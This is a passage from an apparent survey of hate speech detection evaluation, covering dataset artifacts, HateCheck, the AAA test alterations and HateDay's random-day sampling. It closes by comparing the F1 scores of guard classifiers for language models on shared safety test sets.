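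PMI(word, abuse) = log₂ [P(abuse | word) / P(abuse)].

In the Warner data, for example, 14.3% of posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts. The word's PMI with abuse is log₂(0.80 / 0.143), or about 2.5. A word unrelated to abuse would score 0, and a word found only in abusive posts would score log₂(1 / 0.143), or 2.8. If each mention comes from a different post, a program that flags every post containing "Jew" and no others would have a macro F1 of about 75. FastText, which could use every word in the data, scored 71.8.

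When words are ranked by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label, a word that occurs only once, in an abusive post, gets the highest possible score, so the ranking needs a check on how common each word is.

In the Founta tweets, all ten top-ranked words are swear words, slurs or insults, but in the Waseem tweets the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the best predictors in the Warner data, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar data, common Arabic names correlate strongly with abuse.

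Wiegand and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets on 500 other tweets that mention football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 93% of its flags were wrong.

They also deleted 25 harmless topic words from the Waseem data, then trained and tested again. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead deleted the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used, F1 fell to 76.3. Each deletion affected about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

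These losses are probably an underestimate, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 highest-ranked words and did not remove the writing style of the few accounts that wrote most of the abuse. The loss is larger in tests across datasets, where classifiers trained on the other five datasets scored between 59 and 65 on the Waseem tweets, 16 to 21 points below the classifier trained on those tweets. But that gap also includes differences in what annotators counted as abuse. By comparison, the classifier trained on the Kaggle data scored about 85 on the Founta data, and the one trained on the Founta data scored about the same on the Kaggle data.

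None of this requires adaptive overfitting, since a developer would get the inflated 80.5 on the very first run of FastText.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspect words, since most of these tweets will be harmless. *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper that Wiegand co-wrote, argues that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn and proposes dividing such abuse into subtypes and studying each separately.

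### Identity words and other artifacts

A word can predict hate without being an artifact. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) call a cue authentic if it can itself convey hate or profanity, or often appears in hateful contexts, as slurs and "kill" do. A spurious cue is one nobody would expect to signal hate, such as "women" or "people".

They used English datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, choosing ones whose creators had relied on methods other than keyword and user searches. They used weighted PMI to score how strongly each word or word fragment was associated with hate on each platform, then rescaled and averaged the scores. This lowered the ranking of words that predict hate on only one platform, such as "RT" on Twitter. Two annotators then judged whether each of the top 200 items was potentially hateful and whether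 it referred to a minority. Their agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.83 (1 is perfect) after they discussed their differences.

Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT on each platform separately and tested it on all four. In some versions they deleted the spurious words from the training data, and in others they masked them, replacing each with a placeholder that never appears in the test posts. The table shows their results averaged over the 12 pairings of different training and test platforms.

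| Training data | Macro F1 | False alarms on harmless posts with spurious identity words |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Other spurious words masked ("people", "country") | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Spurious identity words deleted ("jews", "women") | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Spurious identity words masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |

Masking identity words halved the false alarms, but it lowered F1 in 11 of the 12 combinations. If these words had predicted hate only because of how one dataset was collected, masking them should have raised F1 on other platforms. Posts that name minorities are apparently more likely to be hateful on all four platforms, so the words do help predict hate. A system that relies on them will still wrongly flag many harmless posts that mention minorities. A leaderboard based on macro F1 would rank the unchanged BERT first, although it makes twice as many of these mistakes.

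When researchers deleted just 25 words from the Waseem tweets, scores fell six points. Masking spurious words in the other datasets made almost no difference, perhaps because those datasets had less topic bias.

### HateCheck

A diagnostic test avoids the artifacts of a single data collection by using examples written or altered to check one ability at a time.

Paul Röttger and colleagues built *HateCheck* this way. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. From a list of 59 abilities, they kept 29 for which they could write short English examples with a clear label. They left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

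Eighteen of the tests contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles hate, made by slightly changing hateful cases ("I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants"). The researchers made most cases by filling in templates with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The final version has 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful. Five annotators checked each case, and their agreement was 0.93.

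The researchers fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets, counting only hate speech as positive. Each model was tested on the test split of its own dataset, and their macro F1 scores were just 70.8 and 70.3, but versions trained on the original, finer labels matched the best published results. They also tested two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

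| Share classified correctly | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| All non-hateful cases | 1,165 | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
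| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The two BERT models classified 63% and 60% of all cases correctly, less than the 69% a program would get by flagging everything. They distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but usually missed words that reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. The one trained on the Davidson tweets also flagged 79% of neutral statements about a group, such as "I live with two Muslims".

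That model also did badly on cases that named women. On cases that differed only in the group named, it was right 35% of the time for women and 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The Davidson labels may explain this, because Davidson and colleagues noticed that their annotators tended to label racist and homophobic words as hate speech but sexist ones as merely offensive.

A high score on harmless cases is informative only when read alongside the score on hateful ones. SiftNinja correctly classified 96% of the harmless statements that negate hate, but only because it flagged hardly anything. It caught 9% of the hateful cases.

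### Altering a dataset's own test posts

HateCheck has the same sentences for every system, so it can miss artifacts specific to one dataset, such as "football". Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021), in *AAA*, generate test posts from each developer's own data instead. AAA stands for "Adversarial Attacks against Abuse", and it alters the test split in four ways:

1. It puts an abusive post in quotation marks inside one of 317 templates taken from real tweets, most of which express disagreement. The result counts as harmless.
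2. It places an abusive post in front of a harmless one. The result counts as abusive.
3. It adds up to five hashtags to an abusive post, using words that predict the harmless class in the training data. The post remains abusive.
4. It adds hashtags to a harmless post, using words that predict abuse but are not themselves abusive. The post remains harmless.

The AAA score is the geometric mean of a system's accuracy on the four sets. Calabrese and colleagues tested three systems on 19,639 tweets combined from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and a later one by Waseem. The systems were a support vector machine (SVM) based on word counts, BERT, and a version of BERT trained to give less weight to 25 identity words.

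| | SVM | BERT | BERT, less weight on identity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the original test posts | 82.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| Abusive post quoted | 51.9 | 35.2 | 19.6 |
| Abusive post placed in front | 45.5 | 61.9 | 74.1 |
| Harmless-looking hashtags added | 33.3 | 51.3 | 73.6 |
| Abusive-looking hashtags added | 59.5 | 60.3 | 40.0 |
| AAA score | 46.5 | 50.9 | 45.5 |

Random guessing scores 50 on AAA. On the Davidson tweets, models had F1 scores between 91.8 and 95.8, but their AAA scores were only 23.7 to 38.2. These are so far below chance partly because AAA is the geometric mean of four accuracies, which penalises uneven results. BERT's four accuracies average 59.5, but its AAA score is 35.5 because it recognised only 4% of the quoted posts as harmless.

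The SVM did best on quoted posts mainly because it had already missed 45.5% of the abusive posts before they were quoted. It would have passed that share even if quoting made no difference, and it actually passed 51.9%. BERT passed 31.0% of the posts before they were quoted and 35.2% after, and the third system passed 17.9% before and 19.6% after. Quoting an abusive post therefore changed few of the systems' decisions.

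All three systems correctly classified 86% to 96% of the counter-speech in HateCheck, which Calabrese and colleagues take as a sign that a fixed test is too lenient. The systems may have scored well because HateCheck's sentences lack the cue words of the Waseem tweets, so nothing triggered a flag. Without the systems' scores on HateCheck's hateful cases, it is hard to tell whether they could distinguish counter-speech from hate or flagged very little of either.

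The third system also passed HateCheck's tests of neutral and positive statements about groups, with 99% or more correct. But it scored 40.0 on harmless posts with abusive-looking hashtags, the worst of the three. When Calabrese and colleagues used only the 25 identity words as hashtags, the third system did better than ordinary BERT (56.9 against 50.0). Reducing its reliance on identity words may have made it rely more on other words.

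### Leaving out offensive posts

How researchers choose the harmless examples also affects what a model learns. Antypas and Camacho-Collados dropped the middle class of the Davidson dataset, offensive language. Kim (2025) tested the effect of doing this in a master's thesis, *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*.

Kim trained RoBERTa five times on only the hateful and clean tweets. On test tweets from those two classes, its macro F1 averaged 0.93. Kim then put the 1,912 offensive tweets back into the test set and counted them as not hateful. The models labelled about 1,553 of them hateful, and precision on hate fell to 0.08 and macro F1 to 0.32. A version trained with the offensive tweets as negative examples had a macro F1 of 0.70.

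The model's training data contained no offensive tweets, so it had no basis for classifying them as hate or clean. When Kim instead tested whether it could separate clean tweets from all the others, the same predictions gave a macro F1 of 0.79. The 0.93 was still misleading, because hate and clean text are easy to separate when nothing in between is present, and moderators face a harder task.

Kim also tested a three-class version on HateCheck, supplemented by cases that Khurana and colleagues had written for *DEFVERIFY*. HateCheck's "non-hateful" label covers both insults and harmless remarks, so Kim and two supervisors relabelled 254 of the cases. Macro F1 was 0.76 on the Davidson test split and 0.37 on the whole revised version of HateCheck (3,855 cases). The five runs had a standard deviation of 1 point on the Davidson split but varied by 7 points on the diagnostic cases, where their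 recall on hate varied by 14 points. Models that score almost the same on their own test split can therefore behave very differently on other text.

### Artificial sentences and fitted tests

One objection to these tests is that their cases are unlike real posts. HateCheck's cases average nine words and have no surrounding conversation, and AAA can join two tweets on unrelated subjects. Some of AAA's labels are also doubtful. AAA added hashtags to harmless posts, and one of the added words was "feminazi". When three annotators checked 100 of these posts, they all agreed that 87 were still harmless.

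The weaknesses also show up outside artificial sentences. The football classifier made its mistakes on real tweets, and the people Röttger and colleagues interviewed complained about the removal of counter-speech more than any other error. Failing a test is good evidence of a weakness, but passing is much weaker evidence of ability. *HateCheck* recommends using its tests alongside real posts.

Developers can also fit a system to a fixed diagnostic test such as HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write extra training examples resembling the tests their system failed. This might teach a model how negation works, or just how to handle HateCheck's sentences. A typical HateCheck test has 140 cases, made from about 20 sentence patterns repeated for seven groups. To find out which the model learned, someone would have to write new sentences that test the same abilities and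 compare the scores.

AAA is harder to memorise because its posts come from each developer's own data. But its templates are public, so a developer could train on quoted posts made with them. Calabrese and colleagues leave open whether choosing models by their AAA score would make the score less useful.

### Does HateCheck still separate systems?

It still exposed large weaknesses in open language models in 2025. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. The fine-tuned BERT models of 2020 had misclassified 67% and 73%. Llama-3 and Flan-T5 handled negation better than BERT, with error rates of 37% and 22%, compared with almost 90%.

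The best recent models have nearly reached the ceiling. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave ten models each dataset's definition of hate speech and had them classify its texts without further training. The table shows seven of these models. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, CoPE is an open model trained to apply a written policy, and the last three in the table are small open models. Dynamic consists of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, while Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain contain real posts.

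| Macro F1 | HateCheck | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 |
| CoPE | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.641 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Decider | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 |
| Laya | 0.701 | 0.655 | 0.695 | 0.733 |

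A macro F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck corresponds to roughly 80 errors in 3,728 cases. The two GPT models differ by about six errors, which could come from misjudging a single sentence pattern that is repeated for seven groups. HateCheck is saturated for models at this level, though small open models still score about 20 points or more below them.

Some of the rise could come from leakage, because HateCheck's cases and labels have been public for years and may be in commercial models' training data. Exposure alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the Qwen models probably learned from much of the same web text and the 4-billion-parameter version still scored only 0.782. GPT-6 Sol also leads on Dynamic, but that dataset is public too, so the lead doesn't rule out leakage.

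Versions of HateCheck in other languages may remain useful for longer. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, one of the harder tests, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages, on which the performance of current models still varies widely.

Models rank differently on real posts than on HateCheck. The GPT models get near-perfect results on HateCheck but are not the best at reproducing annotators' judgements of real comments. Decider trails GPT-6 Sol by 25 points on HateCheck but leads it by 12 on Measuring Hate Speech. Part of this difference may come from how readily each model flags posts, or from labels that don't follow the written definition.

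## HateDay: testing on an ordinary day of Twitter

The Davidson, HatEval and OffensEval test sets all contain far more abuse than a platform does, because their builders searched for abusive posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead sampled at random from all of the tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, about 375 million in total. After dropping retweets, they picked 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

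Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. If any of them chose "hateful", all three looked at the tweet again with an expert. They agreed unanimously on 93.4% of the tweets, partly because almost any set of annotators would agree that most tweets are harmless.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya, so 20,000 tweets yielded about 340 hateful ones in India and about 40 in Kenya.

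### Scores on three kinds of test

For each language, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers. They also tested Perspective and two small open language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which they prompted without further training. They ran every system on the HateDay tweets, on a random tenth of the public hate speech datasets in the language, and on HateCheck where a version existed.

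HateDay measures performance by average precision, which depends on how a system ranks posts from highest to lowest score. Each hateful post has a precision, the percentage of posts up to and including it that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of these percentages, so a perfect ordering gets 100.

| Average precision | Best open classifier: academic data | HateCheck | HateDay | Perspective: academic data | HateCheck | HateDay |
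|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8 | 76.9 | 5.8 | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| French | 35.7 | 89.9 | 16.0 | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| German | 64.3 | 97.2 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 90.2 | – | 3.5 | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 18.7 | 85.8 | 3.1 | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 82.3 | 11.6 | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
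| Turkish | 32.1 | – | 1.9 | 31.4 | – | 6.5 |

The two prompted language models scored between 1.2 and 7.6 on HateDay in these languages. The average across all systems, languages and countries was 87.2 on HateCheck, 40 on the academic data and 9.4 on HateDay.

Leakage may have raised some of the academic scores. A random tenth of the public datasets can include posts that an open classifier was trained on, which could explain the 90.2 in Indonesian.

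### How rarity lowers precision

Most of the fall from 87 to 9 needs no explanation in terms of skill. If π is the share of hateful posts, *R* the recall and *F* the share of other posts that a system wrongly flags, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and it is run on 10,000 posts. In the first column, the same share of them is hateful as in HatEval.

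| | 42% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 3,360 of 4,200 | 80 of 100 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 290 of 5,800 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 92% | 14% |
| F1 on hate | 0.86 | 0.24 |

F1 falls by 62 points even though the error rates are the same in both columns. To keep its precision at 92% on the second set, the classifier could wrongly flag only 0.07% of harmless posts, instead of 5%.

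Average precision also depends on how rare hateful posts are. A system that sorts posts at random scores roughly the percentage of posts that are hateful, which is 69 on the English HateCheck, about 31 on English academic datasets (using the share given in *NaijaHate*) and 0.7 on HateDay. The three averages therefore have very different baselines. However, *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a rare heart condition, points out that a perfect ordering still scores 100 however rare the positives are.

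In a rough model, the rarity of hate could account for the whole drop. Suppose a system's scores for hateful posts and for other posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. When 31% of posts are hateful, its average precision is about 59, which matches Perspective's result on the English academic data. When 0.7% are hateful, it is about 3. The AUC is 0.76 in both cases. Perspective scored 10.1 on the English HateDay tweets, a smaller drop than in the model, probably because random tweets are easier to recognize as harmless than the harmless posts in academic datasets, many of which contain the hateful keywords that researchers searched for.

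### Why a formula can't replace a random sample

A researcher could measure recall and the false alarm rate on a test with plenty of hate, then calculate the precision for any platform from its share of hate. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends this, and argues that matching the real share of positives in the test is often a poor choice. This approach would save labelling costs, but it works only if the posts of each class in the test resemble those on the platform.

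*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can fail on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The researchers labelled 1,000 random posts and 1,000 that Bluesky's own moderation system had flagged. By their labels, which cover all kinds of harmful content, 2.7% of the random posts and 83.7% of the flagged ones were unsafe. They had four current models classify both sets, giving each model Bluesky's full policy.

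| | F1 on flagged posts | F1 on random posts | Precision on random posts | Recall on random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Bluesky's system | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

These figures imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the safe posts in the flagged set, but only 1% or 2% of those in the random set. Bluesky's system had already wrongly flagged the safe posts in the flagged set, so they were unusually hard to classify. With the rates from the flagged set, the formula would predict a precision of 4% on random posts, but the actual precision was 55%. Recall also fell, from 0.97 on the flagged set to 0.67 on the random set.

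The flagged set also cannot be used to rank the systems. Flagging everything in it gives an F1 of 0.91, the same as Bluesky's system, and the four models score only one point higher. On the random posts, they are up to 19 points apart. That set has at most 27 unsafe posts, so the differences in recall amount to two or three posts. But GPT-5.6 made more than twice as many false alarms as Gemini 3.5, which is harder to attribute to chance.

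Gemini's score of 0.60 is higher than any on HateDay, where the best F1 was 0.47, for India. That isn't clear evidence of progress on hate speech, because many of Bluesky's labels concern sexual or violent images, which may be easier to judge. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 94% of Bluesky's "nudity" labels were correct but only 67% of its "intolerant" labels were, even though human moderators assign the "intolerant" labels.

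### Offensive tweets and unfamiliar targets

HateDay also revealed errors that would remain even if hate speech were common. For each sample, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best system scored highest for hate. On average, 32% of these were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the 50 in the English, Arabic, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples.

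Mistaking offensive tweets for hateful ones lowers precision more when hate is rarer. There were 2.5 offensive tweets for every hateful one in French and 19 in Portuguese. A system that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 20% of offensive ones, with no other errors, would have a precision of 62% in French and 17% in Portuguese. So a system can score lower in Portuguese without understanding the language less well.

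Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful remarks to criticise them, or replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. One Portuguese tweet contained "noggers", a gamers' word for "disappointing" that is one letter away from a racist slur.

The systems also missed some kinds of hate more than others. Among hateful tweets that scored below the top 1%, attacks on political groups were over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples and attacks based on gender in 7. Missing misogyny is a real failure, but the missed political attacks partly reflect how hate speech is defined. Many datasets and platforms don't count supporters of a party as a protected group, and a classifier trained on such data learns not to flag attacks on them.

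*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, used a narrower definition of hate speech. Annotators labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day according to Twitter's own policy, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. The average share of hateful tweets across the eight languages was only 0.29%. The best average precision in each language ranged from 2 in Turkish to 31 in French. GPT-5.1, released three years after the tweets, caught most of the hateful ones only by also flagging a great many harmless ones.

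### Does the order of systems change?

Low scores on representative data would matter little for a leaderboard if every system's score fell together, and *NaijaHate* suggests that this can happen. It fine-tuned 13 language models on the same 4,012 Nigerian tweets, selected to contain plenty of hate, then tested them on held-out tweets from that selection and on 29,999 random Nigerian tweets. The table shows seven of the 13, plus a version of XLM-T trained on HateXplain's mostly American posts.

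| Average precision | Held-out tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 83.6 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | 83.4 | 33.7 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 82.3 | 29.7 |
| AfroXLM-R | 79.7 | 24.7 |
| XLM-R Naija | 77.0 | 19.1 |
| AfriBERTa | 70.1 | 12.5 |
| HateBERT | 67.8 | 7.6 |
| XLM-T trained on HateXplain | 84.2 (on HateXplain) | 0.6 |

Apart from a tie on the held-out tweets, only one pair among the 13 models swapped ranks. Most leads grew. BERTweet, for example, led AfriBERTa by 13.5 points on the selected tweets and by 21.5 on the random ones. This is good evidence that a gain on a test full of hate speech can be real, even when the score is far too high. The top three models are too close to rank on either set, since the random sample had only 49 hateful tweets and the models' scores on it have margins of error of more than four points.

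The agreement does not extend to the HateXplain model in the last row, which has the highest home score in the table but is almost useless on Nigerian Twitter. Among other mistakes, it gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting because one word in the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur. The 13 models shared training tweets and labelling rules, and the same team labelled both tests, but systems on a public leaderboard often have different training data and different definitions of hate.

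HateDay compares systems of that kind, and in eight of its 12 samples the system that led on the academic data stayed first. Perspective took the lead in the other four, which were Arabic, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish. In Turkish it went from last of four to first, although it doesn't officially support the language. Perspective also came first in all four languages under the 2026 labels, so these changes are probably not just noise. Leakage could explain why open classifiers had led on the academic data in three of these languages.

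Even a representative sample doesn't settle the ranking for good. The leading system changed for German, the United States and Nigeria between the 2024 and 2026 results, though all the tweets came from the same day. The German lead in 2024 was only half a point. In Nigeria, the open classifier scored 30.9 in 2024 against Perspective's 8.6, but in 2026 Perspective led with 5. The open classifier's drop of at least 26 points is probably too large to be chance alone. The new definition may be responsible, since *NaijaHate*, the source of the open classifier, counts attacks on regional groups such as Northerners as hate, and Twitter's policy did not list region.

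The labels are uncertain even under a fixed definition. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report the original votes for 423 hateful tweets. All three annotators had called 103 of them hateful, and 169 had only one vote for hateful before the review. The random samples also contain few hateful tweets. The Portuguese sample has the fewest, with 32. A system that finds half of those has a recall of 50% with a margin of error of 17 points, so a sample of 30,000 tweets can be less useful than OffensEval's 860 for telling two good systems apart.

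More labelling would narrow the margins of error, but the results would still describe one day on one platform. An election or a terrorist attack on another day might change who is targeted. The annotators saw only text. Collection started about ten minutes after posting, so anything Twitter had removed by then is missing. The country samples are less representative than the language samples because only about a quarter of users gave a location that could be matched to a country.

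### How much people would have to read

No cut-off gave both precision and recall above 50% in any HateDay sample, so automatic removal would either delete many harmless tweets or leave most of the hate. People could instead review the highest-scoring tweets. According to *NaijaHate*, reviewing the top 1% of tweets on Nigerian Twitter, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hate, and reviewing ten times as many would catch only 76%.

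The first version of *HateDay* called such review "prohibitively costly". The published 2025 version says that high moderation rates need substantial human oversight, and the 2026 study concludes that large reductions in exposure to hate are affordable. The conclusion changed because the researchers began measuring exposure, not because they had found a much better classifier.

The 2026 calculation assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three moderators check each tweet, or about 267 tweets per moderator per day. Catching 80% of the hateful tweets in all eight languages would take 26,654 moderators, whose wages would equal 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. They would read roughly 40 tweets for every hateful one they found. But two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% got 80% of all such engagement.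 If moderators checked widely shared tweets first, preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would cost 7.9% of revenue, or 2.6% with one moderator per tweet.

For this kind of work, a moderator needs hateful tweets near the top of the list, and the systems manage that. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A leaderboard could rank systems by the share of hate they place in the top 1%. That share hardly changes with how rare hate is, as long as hate makes up much less than 1% of posts.

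## Benchmarks for classifiers that guard language models

A guard model has to judge each message while the user waits, whereas moderators in the HateDay study could work down a list of posts, starting with the worst. The guard checks the user's prompt before a chatbot answers, or the chatbot's reply before the user sees it, and the application then blocks the message or lets it through. Most guards are themselves language models, fine-tuned for the task. They look for hate speech and other harms, including fraud, weapons and self-harm.

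### The shared test sets

Developers compare guards by their F1 on unsafe items, mostly on a handful of public test sets.

| Test set | Size | Unsafe | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | About 10,000 prompts, half of them for testing | About 7% | Real users' messages to a chatbot |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 texts | 522 | Texts labelled under OpenAI's content policy |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts, most with replies | 754 prompts | Largely prompts written by language models |
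| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 test prompts | 1,059 | NVIDIA's dataset covering many kinds of harm |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | 100 | Plainly dangerous requests |
| HarmBench | 400 prompts | 400 | Harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse |

All six are still in use. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) includes ToxicChat among its 24 prompt benchmarks, and *GLiGuard* (2026) uses the other five. To test classifiers on replies, developers again use HarmBench, which has 602 pairs of prompts and replies according to *FanarGuard* (2025). They also use larger sets such as BeaverTails and SafeRLHF.

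According to *aiXamine* (2025), the builders of WildGuardTest chose topics for its harmful prompts by hand and asked GPT-4 for examples, and three annotators then voted on whether each prompt was harmful. Annotators disagree about such labels roughly as much as they do about hate speech labels. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) cites agreement of about 74% for Aegis and chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 to 0.72 for WildGuard.

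SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain no safe items, so a guard that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on both.

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has one of the fullest comparisons. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for items that some policies would allow and others would not. Strict mode counts these items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

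| F1 on prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard 7B | NemoGuard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 53.8 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.5 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (first version) | 71.5 | 89.4 | 81.4 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 76.4 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
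| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 99.0 | 98.9 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 76.4 | 88.9 | 81.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 85.6 |

For a guard with as many misses as false alarms, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points on Aegis 2.0, 1.7 on WildGuardTest and 2.6 on the OpenAI set. It is about 3 points on ToxicChat, whose test split has many prompts but only about 350 toxic ones.

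The top three guards on Aegis 2.0 are within 0.7 points of one another, and the top three on WildGuardTest are within 0.8, too close for either test to rank them. Llama Guard 3 trails the leader by 10 points on Aegis 2.0 and 12 on WildGuardTest, too large a gap to be due to chance. On SimpleSafetyTests, scores range from 97.4 to 100, a difference of five missed prompts. ToxicChat is the only one of the four tests with a clear leader, Qwen3Guard in loose mode, but in strict mode the same model falls behind three rivals.

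Scores also vary between runs of the same classifier. In *DynaGuard* (2025), the standard deviation of F1 on Aegis 2.0 over three runs was 0.5 points for WildGuard, 1.8 for NemoGuard and 5.3 for Google's ShieldGemma.

### One model with four scores on ToxicChat

Scores can differ more between laboratories than between guards. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to handle more types of input. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a Russian and English guard of the same size, and compared it with 34 other guards. Both teams retested the original Qwen3Guard.

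| F1 on prompts | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, own report (strict / loose) | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, Pham and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, Oblakov and colleagues | UniGuard 0.6B | HiveTraceGuard-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 65.1 / 77.7 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 74.6 | 50.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.5 / 77.6 | 78.8 | 66.1 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.0 / 83.3 | 76.9 | 85 | 75.9 | 82 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 / 85.1 | 85.2 | – | 85.6 | – |

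On ToxicChat, the same model scores from 54.9 to 77.7. Part of the range comes from the choice of mode. The low figure probably also reflects a different selection of ToxicChat prompts. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat is 70.8 in the Qwen report but 43.5 in the rerun by Oblakov and colleagues, and Llama Guard 3's is 53.8 in the report but 29.9 in the rerun. On the OpenAI set, each guard's two scores differ by no more than 0.6 points. A lower share of toxic prompts in the rerun's ToxicChat selection would produce this pattern.

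Scores also depend on how evaluators handle malformed output. NemoGuard's published F1 on WildGuardTest replies is 77.5, but *DynaGuard* reports 64.5. Some of NemoGuard's outputs contained a verdict on the prompt but none on the reply.

In one laboratory's measurements, UniGuard performs about the same as the model it started from. Across eight prompt and reply tests, the change in F1 ranged from −1.0 to +0.3 points and averaged −0.35.

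### Training on the other half of a benchmark

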